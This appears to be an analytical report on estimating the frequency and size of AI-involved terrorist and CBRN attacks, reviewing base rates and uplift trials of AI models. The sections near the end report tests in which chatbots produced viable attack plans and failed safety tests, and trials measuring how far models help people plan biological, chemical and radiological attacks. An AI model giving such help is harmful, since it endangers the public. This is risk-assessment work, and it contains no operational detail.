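| Events in four years | Count alone | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior | Sceptic's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
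| 0 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.13 (0.0001 to 0.63) | 0.25 (0.006 to 0.92) | 0.019 (0.0005 to 0.07) |
| 1 | 0.006 to 1.4 | 0.38 (0.03 to 1.2) | 0.50 (0.06 to 1.4) | 0.037 (0.004 to 0.10) |
| 3 | 0.15 to 2.2 | 0.88 (0.21 to 2.0) | 1.0 (0.27 to 2.2) | 0.074 (0.02 to 0.16) |

The Jeffreys and flat priors are both meant to be neutral, but after four years with no events, the flat prior's estimate is double the Jeffreys estimate. With three events in those four years, it is only 14% higher. The sceptic's estimate is about a seventh of the Jeffreys estimate with no events and about a twelfth with three, because the sceptic's prior carries as much weight as fifty years of evidence and the data cover only four.

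Someone who held the sceptic's prior and then saw three events in four years ought to doubt the prior, because under it the chance of three or more events in that time was about one in 2,500. The formula averages the old years with the new ones without checking whether they are consistent. The most likely explanation for the mismatch would be that the fifty earlier years came before chatbots and are weak evidence about the rate now that chatbots exist.

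### One every five years

If events happen once every five years on average, or 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one is 18% in any given year and 86% in a decade. About one decade in seven would therefore have no events, even if the estimated rate was exactly right. Ten quiet years would not show that the estimate was wrong, though many people would conclude that it was.

By the usual 5% standard, a period without events is evidence against a rate once it would have had less than a 5% chance at that rate. For a rate of 0.2 events a year, that takes 15 years, so somebody who adopts this rate in December 2026 could see no events until late 2041 before the test rejected it. A burst of events could lead to rejection much sooner, since three or more in four years would have only a 4.7% chance.

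Comparing two rates is often more useful than testing one. Suppose the higher rate is one event every five years, or 0.2 a year, and the lower is one every fifty years, or 0.02 a year. A four-year record with exactly one event has a probability of 36% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower, so it favours the higher by about 5 to 1. Ten years without an event have a probability of 14% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower, which favours the lower by about 6 to 1. Each event multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by ten, and each year that passes multiplies them by 0.84, so one event offsets nearly thirteen years without one.

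A person still has to multiply these ratios by their starting odds. After one event in four years, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would give the higher rate an 83% chance, while someone who had started at 10 to 1 against the higher rate would still be at 2 to 1 against.

The factor of ten also shows how much the estimate can depend on how a single case is classified. If Tumbler Ridge were the only candidate for an AI-enabled event, the odds on the higher rate would be ten times as high if officials found that the shooting would not have happened without a chatbot as they would be if officials found that it would have happened anyway.

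### Premises and findings

A hospital planner can ask whether the burns unit could cope with an attack every five years, even if they don't believe that is the true rate. This is most useful when the planner also tries other rates and sees whether the decision changes.

In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) calculated the chance of at least one terrorist attack from 2012 to 2021 being at least as deadly as that of September 11, 2001. The chance was 4–12% assuming 400 deadly terrorist attacks a year worldwide, 19–46% assuming 2,000, and 64–94% assuming 10,000. Each range comes from using three models of how attack sizes vary. A reader who thinks 2,000 attacks a year is too many can use the estimate for 400 instead.

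Some rates are partly estimated and partly assumed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, puts the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at 0.15% a year before further advances in AI, with a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti got this figure by multiplying several quantities, not by counting past epidemics of this kind. One of those quantities is the share of capable people who would try in a given year, which Righetti puts at about 0.3 in a million for people with laboratory-biology doctorates. That input could easily be wrong by a large factor, but Righetti prints it beside the result, says that any single assessment relies heavily on subjective judgment, and provides a calculator for readers who prefer other inputs. The estimate can't soon be corrected by observation, since it would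 take about 2,000 years without such an epidemic to reject a rate of 0.15% a year at the 5% level.

An assumed frequency starts to look like a finding when a writer drops the word "suppose". This is easy to do by accident, because the arithmetic makes an assumption look like a result. "There is an 86% chance of an attack within ten years" sounds like a measurement, but it only restates the assumption that attacks happen once every five years on average. The added precision comes from the formula 1 − e^(−2), not from evidence about attackers. A second author may then cite the 86% and a third may cite both, so that the figure seems to have several sources. Readers can check such a figure by asking what observation would have changed it. A rate estimated from a record would have been different if the count of events had been different, whereas an assumed frequency would have been different only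 if the person who assumed it had chosen another.

### A rate that grows

AI use has grown quickly, so a constant rate is hard to defend. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2 events a year and doubles every two years. After a decade it reaches 6.4 a year, and the expected total over the ten years is about 18 events, compared with 2 at a constant rate of 0.2. About nine of the 18 would come in the last two years. The early years would give little warning, since there is a 48% chance of at most one event in the first four.

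Growth also changes the rate we estimate from an existing record. If the rate has been doubling every two years, the past four years provide only as much exposure as 2.2 years at today's rate. With one event in those four years, the estimated current rate is about 0.46 a year instead of 0.25. With no events, the upper bound is 1.4 a year instead of 0.75.

A short record can't show whether the rate is growing. If three events occur over four years, the chance that all three fall in the second half is 12.5% with a constant rate and 30% with a rate that doubles every two years. Even this most lopsided outcome would favour growth by only 2.4 to 1. The case that the rate is growing has to rest on data about how many people use AI and how much it helps them.

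Dividing by user-years instead would account for growth in the number of users, but only if the rate per user stays the same. The rate of AI-involved attacks per user can't stay the same once nearly every attacker uses AI. For AI-enabled attacks, a constant rate per user is doubtful even now, because a more capable model could raise the rate and better safeguards could lower it.

The rate of attacks can change greatly even without AI. The database that Clauset and Woodard used contains 180 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, a twenty-fold rise. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan account for much of it. Anyone who estimated a rate from the four years up to 1999 would have been badly wrong about the next ten, however carefully they calculated the interval. Clauset and Woodard defend a constant process as a reasonable approximation for the whole world over several decades,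 but they think it is unlikely to be accurate in the long term.

### Clusters and imitation

Events are not independent if one attack inspires another. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, using 176 American shootings from 2006 to 2013 in which at least four people died, not counting the killer. Their model adds a temporary increase after each event to a background rate that can drift over time. They found that the increase lasted 13 days on average and that each mass shooting led to about 0.30 more (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56). The distance between shootings made no clear difference, as one would expect if national news coverage spread the idea.

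For shootings with three or fewer deaths, Towers and colleagues found no significant effect. They suggest that such shootings are too common to cause a sensation. But the estimate was 0.28 (interval 0.00 to 0.62), almost the same as for larger shootings. We can't tell from these data whether smaller shootings are less contagious or whether the effect is just harder to measure.

If each event leads to an average of 0.30 others, and those lead to more in turn, each initial event grows into a cluster of 1.43 events on average. A rate of one event every five years, or 0.2 a year, then corresponds to 0.14 clusters a year. The chance of a decade with no events rises from 14% to 25%, and it takes about 21 years without an event, not 15, to reject the rate. Bursts also become more common. The variance of the count roughly doubles, so three events provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent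 ones, and the exact intervals given earlier are too narrow.

The effect may be larger. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, fitted a related model to four databases without assuming how quickly the effect fades. They estimated that only about 10% to 54% of mass shootings, depending on the database, were background events, and that earlier shootings had triggered the rest. The lower end is hard to believe. Their model has a constant background rate and lets one shooting trigger another more than a year later, so a gradual rise in shootings could look like imitation. Towers and colleagues guarded against this by letting the background rate follow a moving average.

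Four events are far too few to measure imitation among AI-involved attacks. Imitation seems likely, since its proposed cause is publicity and these attacks get a lot of it. Attacks also cluster for other reasons. One armed group may carry out a series of them, or a war may lead to many mistaken strikes in a few months. In such cases it makes more sense to estimate how often a campaign or war begins and, separately, how many events occur in each one.

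### When the clock starts

People often begin a record with the first case they know about. Such a record contains at least one event whatever the true rate is, so the first event gives no information about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving it out of the count. In the four-year example, suppose the analyst chose to start the record on the day of the only event. The chance of another event in the fifth year is then 20%, the same as after four years with no events. Counting the first event would wrongly raise it to 36%.

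The count of four AI-involved events may have this problem, because it starts in January 2025 and the New Orleans attack took place on the first day of that month. All four events count if the start date is just the beginning of a calendar year. If somebody chose it because of the attack, only three count, and the interval moves from 0.57–5.3 to 0.32–4.6 events a year.

Ending the observation period at an event causes a similar error. Journalists and officials tend to ask how common something is just after it has happened. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 events a year, and someone estimates it by dividing one by the number of years until the first event. There is a one-in-four chance that the event will come within about 17 months, and the estimate will then be at least 0.7 a year, three and a half times the true rate.

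*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the clock when the event becomes markedly more likely, and averaging over several dates if no single one stands out. For AI misuse, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious choice. The clock could also start later, when models became good enough to help with more than looking things up. One event since November 2022 gives a rate of 0.25 a year, and one since January 2025 gives 0.52.

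### Definitions chosen after the event

The choice of definition can matter even more than the choice of dates. Boyd and Molyneux's four databases of mass shootings in the United States contain between 92 and 2,669 events. This is partly because they cover different periods, but their annual rates also differ widely. The magazine Mother Jones, which requires three deaths, has about 4 a year. The Gun Violence Archive, which requires four people shot and does not exclude gang violence, has about 308. A Stanford University database and one from the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, both require three people shot, but Stanford's has about 15 a year and Brady's about 60. Since their thresholds are the same, most of that gap probably comes from how thoroughly each group searched and which kinds of shooting it left out.

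An analyst who picks a definition after seeing the cases can get almost any rate, and may do so in good faith. Suppose there are five kinds of AI-enabled attack, each with a true rate of one every twenty years. The chance that a particular kind occurs within four years is 18%, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 63%. When one occurs, people define a category around it, count one event in four years and report a rate of 0.25 per year, which is five times too high for that kind of attack. Nobody reports a rate for the kinds that didn't occur. A casualty threshold set just low enough to include the latest attack can mislead in the same way.

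Fixing the definition first and counting only later events guards against tailoring it to known events. California's legislators had settled on a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by September 2025, before the attacks in New Delhi and Tumbler Ridge. No attack in the public record since then appears to meet the law's casualty definition. But that record covers only about 14 months, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.6 events a year.

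## What attacks before AI show about frequency and size

Only a handful of attacks have involved AI, but terrorism databases contain thousands of cases going back to 1968. These older attacks show how often people have tried to use the weapons that AI might put within their reach, and how many small attacks happen for each large one. Using them means assuming that future attackers will resemble past ones. Past attackers also had no AI, so their record gives only a baseline, and any effect of AI has to be added to it.

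### Chemical and biological attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, probably tried harder than any other private group to kill with biological and chemical weapons. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on them in today's money. Its members tried several times to make biological agents, including anthrax, and failed. They then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. In 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.

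AI companies worry most about a novice with a chatbot, and neither attacker was much like that. Aum had money, staff and laboratories and still failed to make an effective biological weapon, which suggests that doing so was hard. Ivins, if he was guilty, had gained the necessary skills years earlier through his job.

Wider counts give very different rates for such attempts. W. Seth Carus, a historian of biological weapons, found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists who took an interest in these weapons, or about one every seven years. Eight of the 14 acquired an agent. The University of Maryland's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists 581 attempts to obtain one, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Of the 581 attempts, 130 were biological, and 26 of those (20%) succeeded. The 130 biological attempts span roughly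 three decades, which is about four a year, or thirty times Carus's rate. Some of that gap may be a real increase, but most of it probably comes from differences in what each source counts as a case.

The number of relevant cases falls quickly as the definition narrows to the attacker Righetti studies, an individual who sets out to start an epidemic. Individuals account for 48 of the 130 biological attempts, but only 13 remain after excluding toxins, which are poisons and can't spread from person to person. Among those whose education Righetti could establish, at least half had a degree, which suggests six or seven graduates in 30 years. In a separate review of past cases, the researcher Rose Hadshar asked which attackers would have chosen an epidemic agent if they had been able to make one. She estimated two or three since 1970. Aum was the only strong candidate, and six others were possible.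 The older record therefore contains anywhere from about two relevant cases to hundreds, depending on how narrowly they are defined.

Attackers who obtain a weapon also often fail to kill anyone with it. According to figures Righetti takes from the Global Terrorism Database, only about 25% of terrorist attacks of all kinds in Europe and 11% of those in the United States killed anyone. No terrorist has ever started an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, the outcome Righetti models. If we count from 1970, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% a year for such an epidemic. Righetti's estimate for lone attackers, 0.15% a year, is well below that bound, but a rate thirty times higher would also be below it.

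These figures exclude attacks by governments because the database covers only non-state groups. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, probably more people than were killed in all the database's main Western cases of chemical and biological terrorism.

### Plots that leave no record

Public records may miss many attempts to use ricin, a plant toxin. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true number was above ten a year, more than thirty times as high. But they were estimating how many people intend to use ricin, which would include some who gave up before doing anything a database would count. Their estimate was also a belief rather than a count that others could check.

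The public number is probably too low. American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop, and they may prefer to keep them quiet. Gill (2013), commenting on Clauset and Woodard's paper in *Discussion of “Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events”*, adds that attackers cancel or change their plans, and that governments sometimes have reasons to hide the plots they foil. A database of attacks that happened is therefore a poor sample of the attacks people planned.

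When a database omits failed attempts, attempts look rarer than they are and success looks more likely. The CBRN database contains 263 successes and 318 failures, a success rate of 45%. If it missed another 318 failures, the actual rate would be 29%. If it missed 29 failures for every one it contains, there would have been about 9,800 attempts, and fewer than 3% would have succeeded. The number of successes is the same in all three cases, so the missing failures don't affect an estimate of how often people obtained these weapons in the past.

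Failed attempts matter much more for estimating what AI could change. Suppose attackers succeed once a decade. If they make three attempts a decade, even perfect help could only triple the number of successes. If they make a hundred attempts a decade and nearly all fail for lack of skill, perfect help could raise the number of successes a hundredfold. Better advice might be most useful to the people who tried and failed unnoticed, and we know least about them.

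Schoenberg (2013), in another of the six comments, writes that few large attacks are likely to be missing, but people can disagree about whether an attack was terrorism or a battle, and about where one event ends and the next begins.

### How many people would try

Since almost nobody has tried to start an epidemic, Righetti compares such attempts with other rare acts. An attempt means at least a month of serious effort in a given year, and rates are given in attempts per million people per year. Most of the comparisons concern people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Righetti estimates that about 20 million of these graduates worldwide could afford the equipment.

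One comparison uses the past cases most like an epidemic attack. Righetti puts the number at two in 30 years, which the report converts to 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. But at that rate, 20 million graduates would make six attempts in 30 years. The rate for two attempts is about 0.0033 per million graduates a year.

Righetti also compares epidemic attacks with plots to assassinate the US president, of which there have been 32 known cases since the Second World War. Epidemic attacks may well be rarer, but many attempts of both kinds go unrecorded, so Righetti treats the two as about equally common. The main text of the report gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year, while its appendix gives one per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years comes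 to about 14 billion person-years. That makes the rate 0.0023 per million people a year, about forty times lower than the main text's figure.

Righetti's third approach starts with beliefs that could justify mass killing, such as apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity and the most radical forms of environmentalism. From the sizes of online communities and the volume of internet searches, Righetti guesses that 0.05% to 0.5% of working-age Americans might tell a pollster that they would welcome a pandemic. Between 2% and 8% of those people, before an upward adjustment, would hold the belief in an extreme form. Each year, between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of these extremists would act on it, a range based on American jihadists, the American far right and British climate protesters. Of their acts, 10% to 50% would be attempts to start an epidemic. The median estimate is one attempt every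 ten years in the United States, or about 0.0005 per million people a year, with a 90% interval from one attempt in 180 years to nearly two a year. Righetti thinks this approach is more likely to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it, because many killers have no ideology or invent one afterwards.

The table applies each rate to the same 20 million graduates. The rates are recalculated from the counts and populations in Righetti's report.

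| Comparison class | Attempts per million people per year | Implied attempts by 20 million graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin | 0.010 | One every 5 years |
| Cases most like an epidemic attack | 0.0033 | One every 15 years |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.0023 | One every 22 years |
| The same plots, with the main text's denominator | 0.08 | One every 7 or 8 months |
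| People with extreme beliefs (median) | 0.0005 | One every 100 years |

The estimated rate changes by a factor of 20 with a different comparison class, and by a factor of more than 30 with a single error in the denominator. Rates of other kinds of violence give a loose upper bound. Public mass shootings in the United States happened about once per 66 million adult-years between 1976 and 2018, and Righetti thinks epidemic attacks are at least ten times rarer.

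Righetti's conclusions differ by a similar factor. The main text gives a rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates a year, with a 90% credible interval of 0.003 to 0.3, but the appendix gives one in a billion, which is 0.001 per million. The main text's rate implies an attempt by a graduate every 20 months, and the appendix's implies one every 50 years. Any model that multiplies attempts by their chance of success will therefore produce results that differ thirtyfold depending on which rate it uses. The table alone supports a rate nearer the appendix's. The two known cases would fit the main text's rate only if about eight attempts went unrecorded for every one recorded, which could be true if the specialists are even roughly right about ricin.

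The choice of whom to count in the denominator has an even larger effect. Two cases in 30 years is a rate of 0.44 per million people per year if we count only the 150,000 or so with doctorates in laboratory biology, but 0.0003 if we count all 220 million people in Righetti's three educational groups. Both rates give one attempt every 15 years when multiplied by the population they came from, but they give very different results when applied to other people. If AI gave a million more people the ability to make an epidemic agent, we would expect them to make an attempt every two or three years at the first rate and every 3,300 years at the second.

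Newly able people would probably fall in between. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought trained biologists were more likely to try, since they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. If the chance of success affects willingness, making an attack easier would also lead more people to attempt one, and a rate from a time when attacks were hard would not include those people.

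Rates can also change between periods. White (2013), in another comment on Clauset and Woodard, uses the example of US presidential assassinations. A forecaster in 1864 would have predicted none in the next 40 years because there had never been one, but assassins had killed three presidents by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 would have used those 40 years to predict five in the twentieth century, and there was only one more. Terrorists' choices of weapon and cause also come in waves. Righetti cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

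### From small attacks to large ones

The sizes of past attacks follow a more regular pattern than their timing. Clauset and Woodard studied these sizes using a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist events worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked whether the record of smaller attacks should have led people to expect one as large as that of September 11, 2001.

They first removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count, so that it could not influence the answer. The largest remaining event was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in August 2007. They then fitted a curve to the sizes of the larger attacks, usually those with at least ten deaths, and used it to calculate the chance that an attack at least as large as the one they had removed would occur in the period. To see how much the answer depended on chance, they used a method called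 a bootstrap. They drew a new sample of the same size at random from the actual events, allowing repeats, and fitted the curve again. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

Three families of curve fitted the data about equally well. The log-normal gave an 11% chance of at least one such attack in the 40 years, the stretched exponential 19%, and the power law 30% or 35%, depending on whether the curve had to start at ten deaths. The published range of 11–35% covers only these best estimates, and the 90% intervals around them run from 6% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that an attack of this size was not an outlier. If the yearly chance was constant, their range implies one such attack roughly every 90 to 340 years on average. White points out that the same result sounds ominous as a percentage over 40 years but harmless as a daily chance of around 1 in 100,000.

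The power law is the simplest of the three curves. Among attacks with at least ten deaths, the share with at least x deaths is

(x ÷ 10)^(−1.4)

The paper usually quotes an exponent of 2.4, which describes how quickly the chance of exactly x deaths falls as x grows. For the chance of at least x deaths, the exponent is 1.4, because adding up the chances of all larger sizes lowers it by one. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, attacks with at least 10x deaths are about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least x. It is easy to use 2.4 by mistake, which would make them seem about 250 times rarer.

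The database contains 994 attacks with at least ten deaths. The formula predicts about 40 with at least 100 deaths, between one and two with at least 1,000, and 0.06 with at least 10,000. Excluding September 11, 33 attacks killed more than 100 people, so the formula does well in this range. It predicts 0.38 attacks with at least 2,749 deaths in 40 years, or a 32% chance of at least one.

With a curve like this, we can estimate the rate of large attacks involving AI from the rate of smaller ones. Since January 2025, there have been two attacks with more than ten deaths in which the attackers had used some product with AI in it, or about one a year. If the sizes of such attacks follow the pattern from before AI, we should expect one with at least 50 deaths about every ten years, one with at least 100 every 25 years, and one with at least 1,000 every 630 years. All these figures are uncertain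 because they are based on only two attacks. By the exact method, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 3.8 a year. The figures also assume that AI makes attacks more or less common without making them larger.

Under the power law, attacks that kill ten times as many people happen 25 times less often, so each tenfold step in size contributes about 40% as many expected deaths as the one below it. Only one in 630 attacks with at least ten deaths would kill 1,000 or more, but those attacks would account for about 16% of the deaths.

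A slightly smaller exponent would reverse this, so that each tenfold step up in size added more expected deaths than the last. Clauset and Woodard estimated a tail exponent of about 0.92 for attacks before 1998, which in this database are mostly international. At that exponent, attacks ten times larger are only about eight times rarer. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average. In practice, the size of the population limits the number of deaths, but the average per attack would depend almost entirely on that limit.

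### The dispute over the largest attacks

Most of the critics accepted the curve for moderate-sized attacks but doubted how far it extended to larger ones. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a heavy tail, a light tail or a fixed maximum. Their estimate of the chance of an event as large as September 11 depended on which attacks they included. It was 9% with all 853 attacks that killed more than ten people, 1% with the 102 that killed more than 50, and close to zero with the 33 that killed more than 100.

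They defended the higher cut-offs by comparing attacks to rain. Ordinary thunderstorms cause most rainfall, but in the southern United States tropical storms cause most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms are a doubtful guide to the worst floods. Similarly, they doubted that 853 attacks were comparable to September 11. That doubt is fair, because the September 11 plot took far more planning than most bombings. But their lowest estimate rests on 33 events and leaves out September 11, the one very large attack. Leaving it out is reasonable when testing whether it was an outlier, but a forecast should include it, which would probably raise the estimate considerably.

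Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of an event as large as September 11. The single power law did not fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings well. When Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. He also asked whether the power law allowed impossible attacks. It implies a 5% chance that the worst attack of the 40 years would have killed at least about 12,000 people, and a 1% chance of at least 37,000, which is hard to imagine with knives or guns. Schoenberg suggested another curve with a lighter tail, which seismologists use for earthquakes, and thought it might make September 11 an outlier after all.

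Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) also criticized the uncertainty intervals. They ran Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. The 90% intervals should have contained that probability about 90% of the time. They did so in four of six set-ups, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard, in their *Rejoinder* (2013), answered that a flexible curve can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample, and that this risk grows as a higher cut-off leaves fewer events. They preferred the power law because it is simpler and because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose between curves fitted to samples of different sizes.

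The existing data can't settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about sizes at which there has been one event or none. Their curves differ little between ten and 100 deaths, where there are hundreds of events. So it seems safe to convert a rate for attacks with ten deaths into a rate for attacks with 50, the number in the California and New York laws, as long as the attacks are of a familiar kind. Converting it into a rate for attacks with thousands of deaths requires choosing a curve, and that choice can change the answer from one in three to almost zero.

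Forecasting the number of attacks is a separate problem. Mohler noted that the wide range of Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 came more from the number of attacks they assumed than from the curves. He modelled how that number had risen and fallen since 1980 and expected 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade, which supported their middle scenario of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. Gill objected to treating 40 years of terrorism as one process. Over that period, home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe but grown in India and parts of the former Soviet bloc.

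For AI, the mixture of weapons in the database is probably the most serious limitation. Explosives contributed the most to the estimated risk of a very large attack. For chemical and biological weapons, the estimated chance of an event as large as September 11 was only 2.3% over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. These attacks can be very large but were rare at every size, so the curve mostly describes bombs and guns. Unlike a blast, an infection can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so the record doesn't show how the sizes of deliberate epidemics would vary.

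### Events with no precedent

A record of past attacks can't contain a kind of attack that nobody has carried out. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) connect this with what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. A base rate covers only the first group. They think AI is harder to assess than a new drug, because doctors already know what harms such as liver damage look like and only have to find out how often the drug causes them.

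The objection is stronger for new kinds of attack than for new sizes. When Clauset and Woodard ran their method on only the attacks from before 1998, it gave a 48% chance of an event as large as September 11 over the 40-year period, with an interval of 31% to 61%. Someone using this method in 1998 could have assigned a substantial probability to an attack far deadlier than most people expected, without knowing how it would happen. A fitted curve can extend beyond the largest past event, so someone using one can avoid Lucretius's mistake. But the curve is fitted to the sizes of past attacks, and an attack that works in a new way may not follow it.

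Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on American terrorism insurance. The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise specifies the street corner, time of day and wind for a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, so that an insurer can work out which of its customers would make claims. The exercise is mainly for estimating how much the attack would cost, not how likely it is.

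Under the proposal, an agency would write a similarly detailed story about a catastrophe involving AI. Separate underwriters would estimate its probability and cost, and revise these estimates in light of real events. The agency would combine the results into an updated risk estimate and publish it with the story before writing the next one. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and the stories to explain what caused the harm and what could have prevented it. They argue that this would correct complacency by moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster may look less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

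The proposal is better suited to estimating losses than frequencies. A bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters would need to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. Deciding how wide that class is raises the reference-class problem again, with no cases to help. The total could also grow with the number of stories. If underwriters gave each of 100 distinct scenarios a 0.1% chance per year, the combined rate would be 0.1 a year, and another 100 scenarios would double it even though nothing in the world had changed. To prevent this, they would need to start with an estimate for everything that nobody had yet imagined and subtract from it as the stories accumulated.

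Most of the estimates, like Righetti's, also could not be corrected by observation any time soon. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't remove the deepest uncertainty. Its advantage over a count of past attacks is that it gives a new kind of event a number above zero, with a written explanation that others can dispute.

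## Trials of how much AI helps an attacker

Attack rates from before AI don't include any attacks AI has added, and counting the attackers who used a chatbot doesn't show how many it added. If 40% of adults use chatbots, about 40% of attackers would have used one even if chatbots caused no extra attacks. Estimating the number of extra attacks requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't, and researchers have done this in controlled trials.

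### How many AI-involved attacks are extra

The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of attacks by people who use AI divided by the rate the same people would have had without it. Among AI-involved attacks, the share that would not have happened without AI is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

If the relative risk were 1.5, the people behind the twelve plots in Europe and North America that ICCT analysed would have produced 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 plots without AI, so four of the twelve would not have happened. The formula gives the same share, (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or a third. Those four do not include any plot that would have happened anyway but that AI made more dangerous.

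The table shows the results for several values of the relative risk, assuming that 40% of people use chatbots and that users and non-users would be equally likely to attack if chatbots did not exist.

| Relative risk | Share of attackers who use chatbots | Extra plots among twelve that involve AI | Extra attacks as a share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 1.1 | 4% |
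| 1.5 | 50% | 4 | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 6 | 29% |
| 4 | 73% | 9 | 55% |

In principle, researchers could estimate the relative risk from real cases by checking whether chatbot use is more common among attackers than among similar people who never attacked anyone. If 50% of attackers and 40% of similar people used chatbots, researchers would need about 190 attackers whose devices police had searched to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can't use ICCT's twelve plots for this because ICCT chose them for involving AI. Many suspects are also teenagers, who probably use chatbots more than adults do, so comparing them with all adults would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

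Two prominent tests from 2026 don't provide a relative risk either, because they measure whether models answer, not whether attacks increase. The US Government Accountability Office obtained what it judged to be viable attack plans from the four most-used chatbots, as Mascaro reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Three in five of more than 130 models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

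### Trials that end with a written plan

Most trials ask people to write a plan and have experts grade it, since nobody can let volunteers carry out an attack. In an early trial, published in 2024, the American research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. But a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

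The difference was larger in Anthropic's 2025 trial. Gupta and colleagues report that participants using one Anthropic model scored 2.53 times as high on their plans as people with only the internet, and those using another scored 1.70 times as high. A ratio of scores isn't a relative risk, though. If one serious error is enough to ruin an attack, a plan that improves from 30 to 76 points out of 100 may still have no chance of working.

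A later Anthropic trial, reported in April 2026, counted such errors. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best ones had two critical failures.

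It is hard to know how such an improvement affects the chance of success. If the number of critical failures followed a Poisson distribution, the chance of none would be about 0.14% at an average of 6.6 and 1.4% at an average of 4.3. Reducing critical failures by a third would then make success ten times as likely. The actual counts seem to have varied less than a Poisson distribution would predict, so both chances were probably smaller. Still, the relative uplift can be large when scores differ only modestly, or absent when they differ a lot.

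Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial. Their 527 participants were not experts, though most had taken at least one relevant college course. Each received a fictional attacker's profile, a budget and a goal. The goal was to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, where it was to obtain and smuggle material. Some planned with only ordinary internet search, some with an unreleased AI model, and some with the model only on the second day. The graders did not know which plans came from people with AI.

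The researchers defined "material uplift" in advance. The model had to improve at least one measure by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of that measure's scale, for both new and revised plans. It met this standard for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then added safeguards, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

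The model gave good instruction much more often than it gave material uplift. Experts rated its instruction as expert standard or better in 19% to 69% of the cases they rated, depending on the type of weapon, and it passed the researchers' threshold for instruction on all four types. But only the radiological plans were materially better than plans made with public tools. Someone who had seen only the model's answers could easily have concluded that it gave uplift for all four types.

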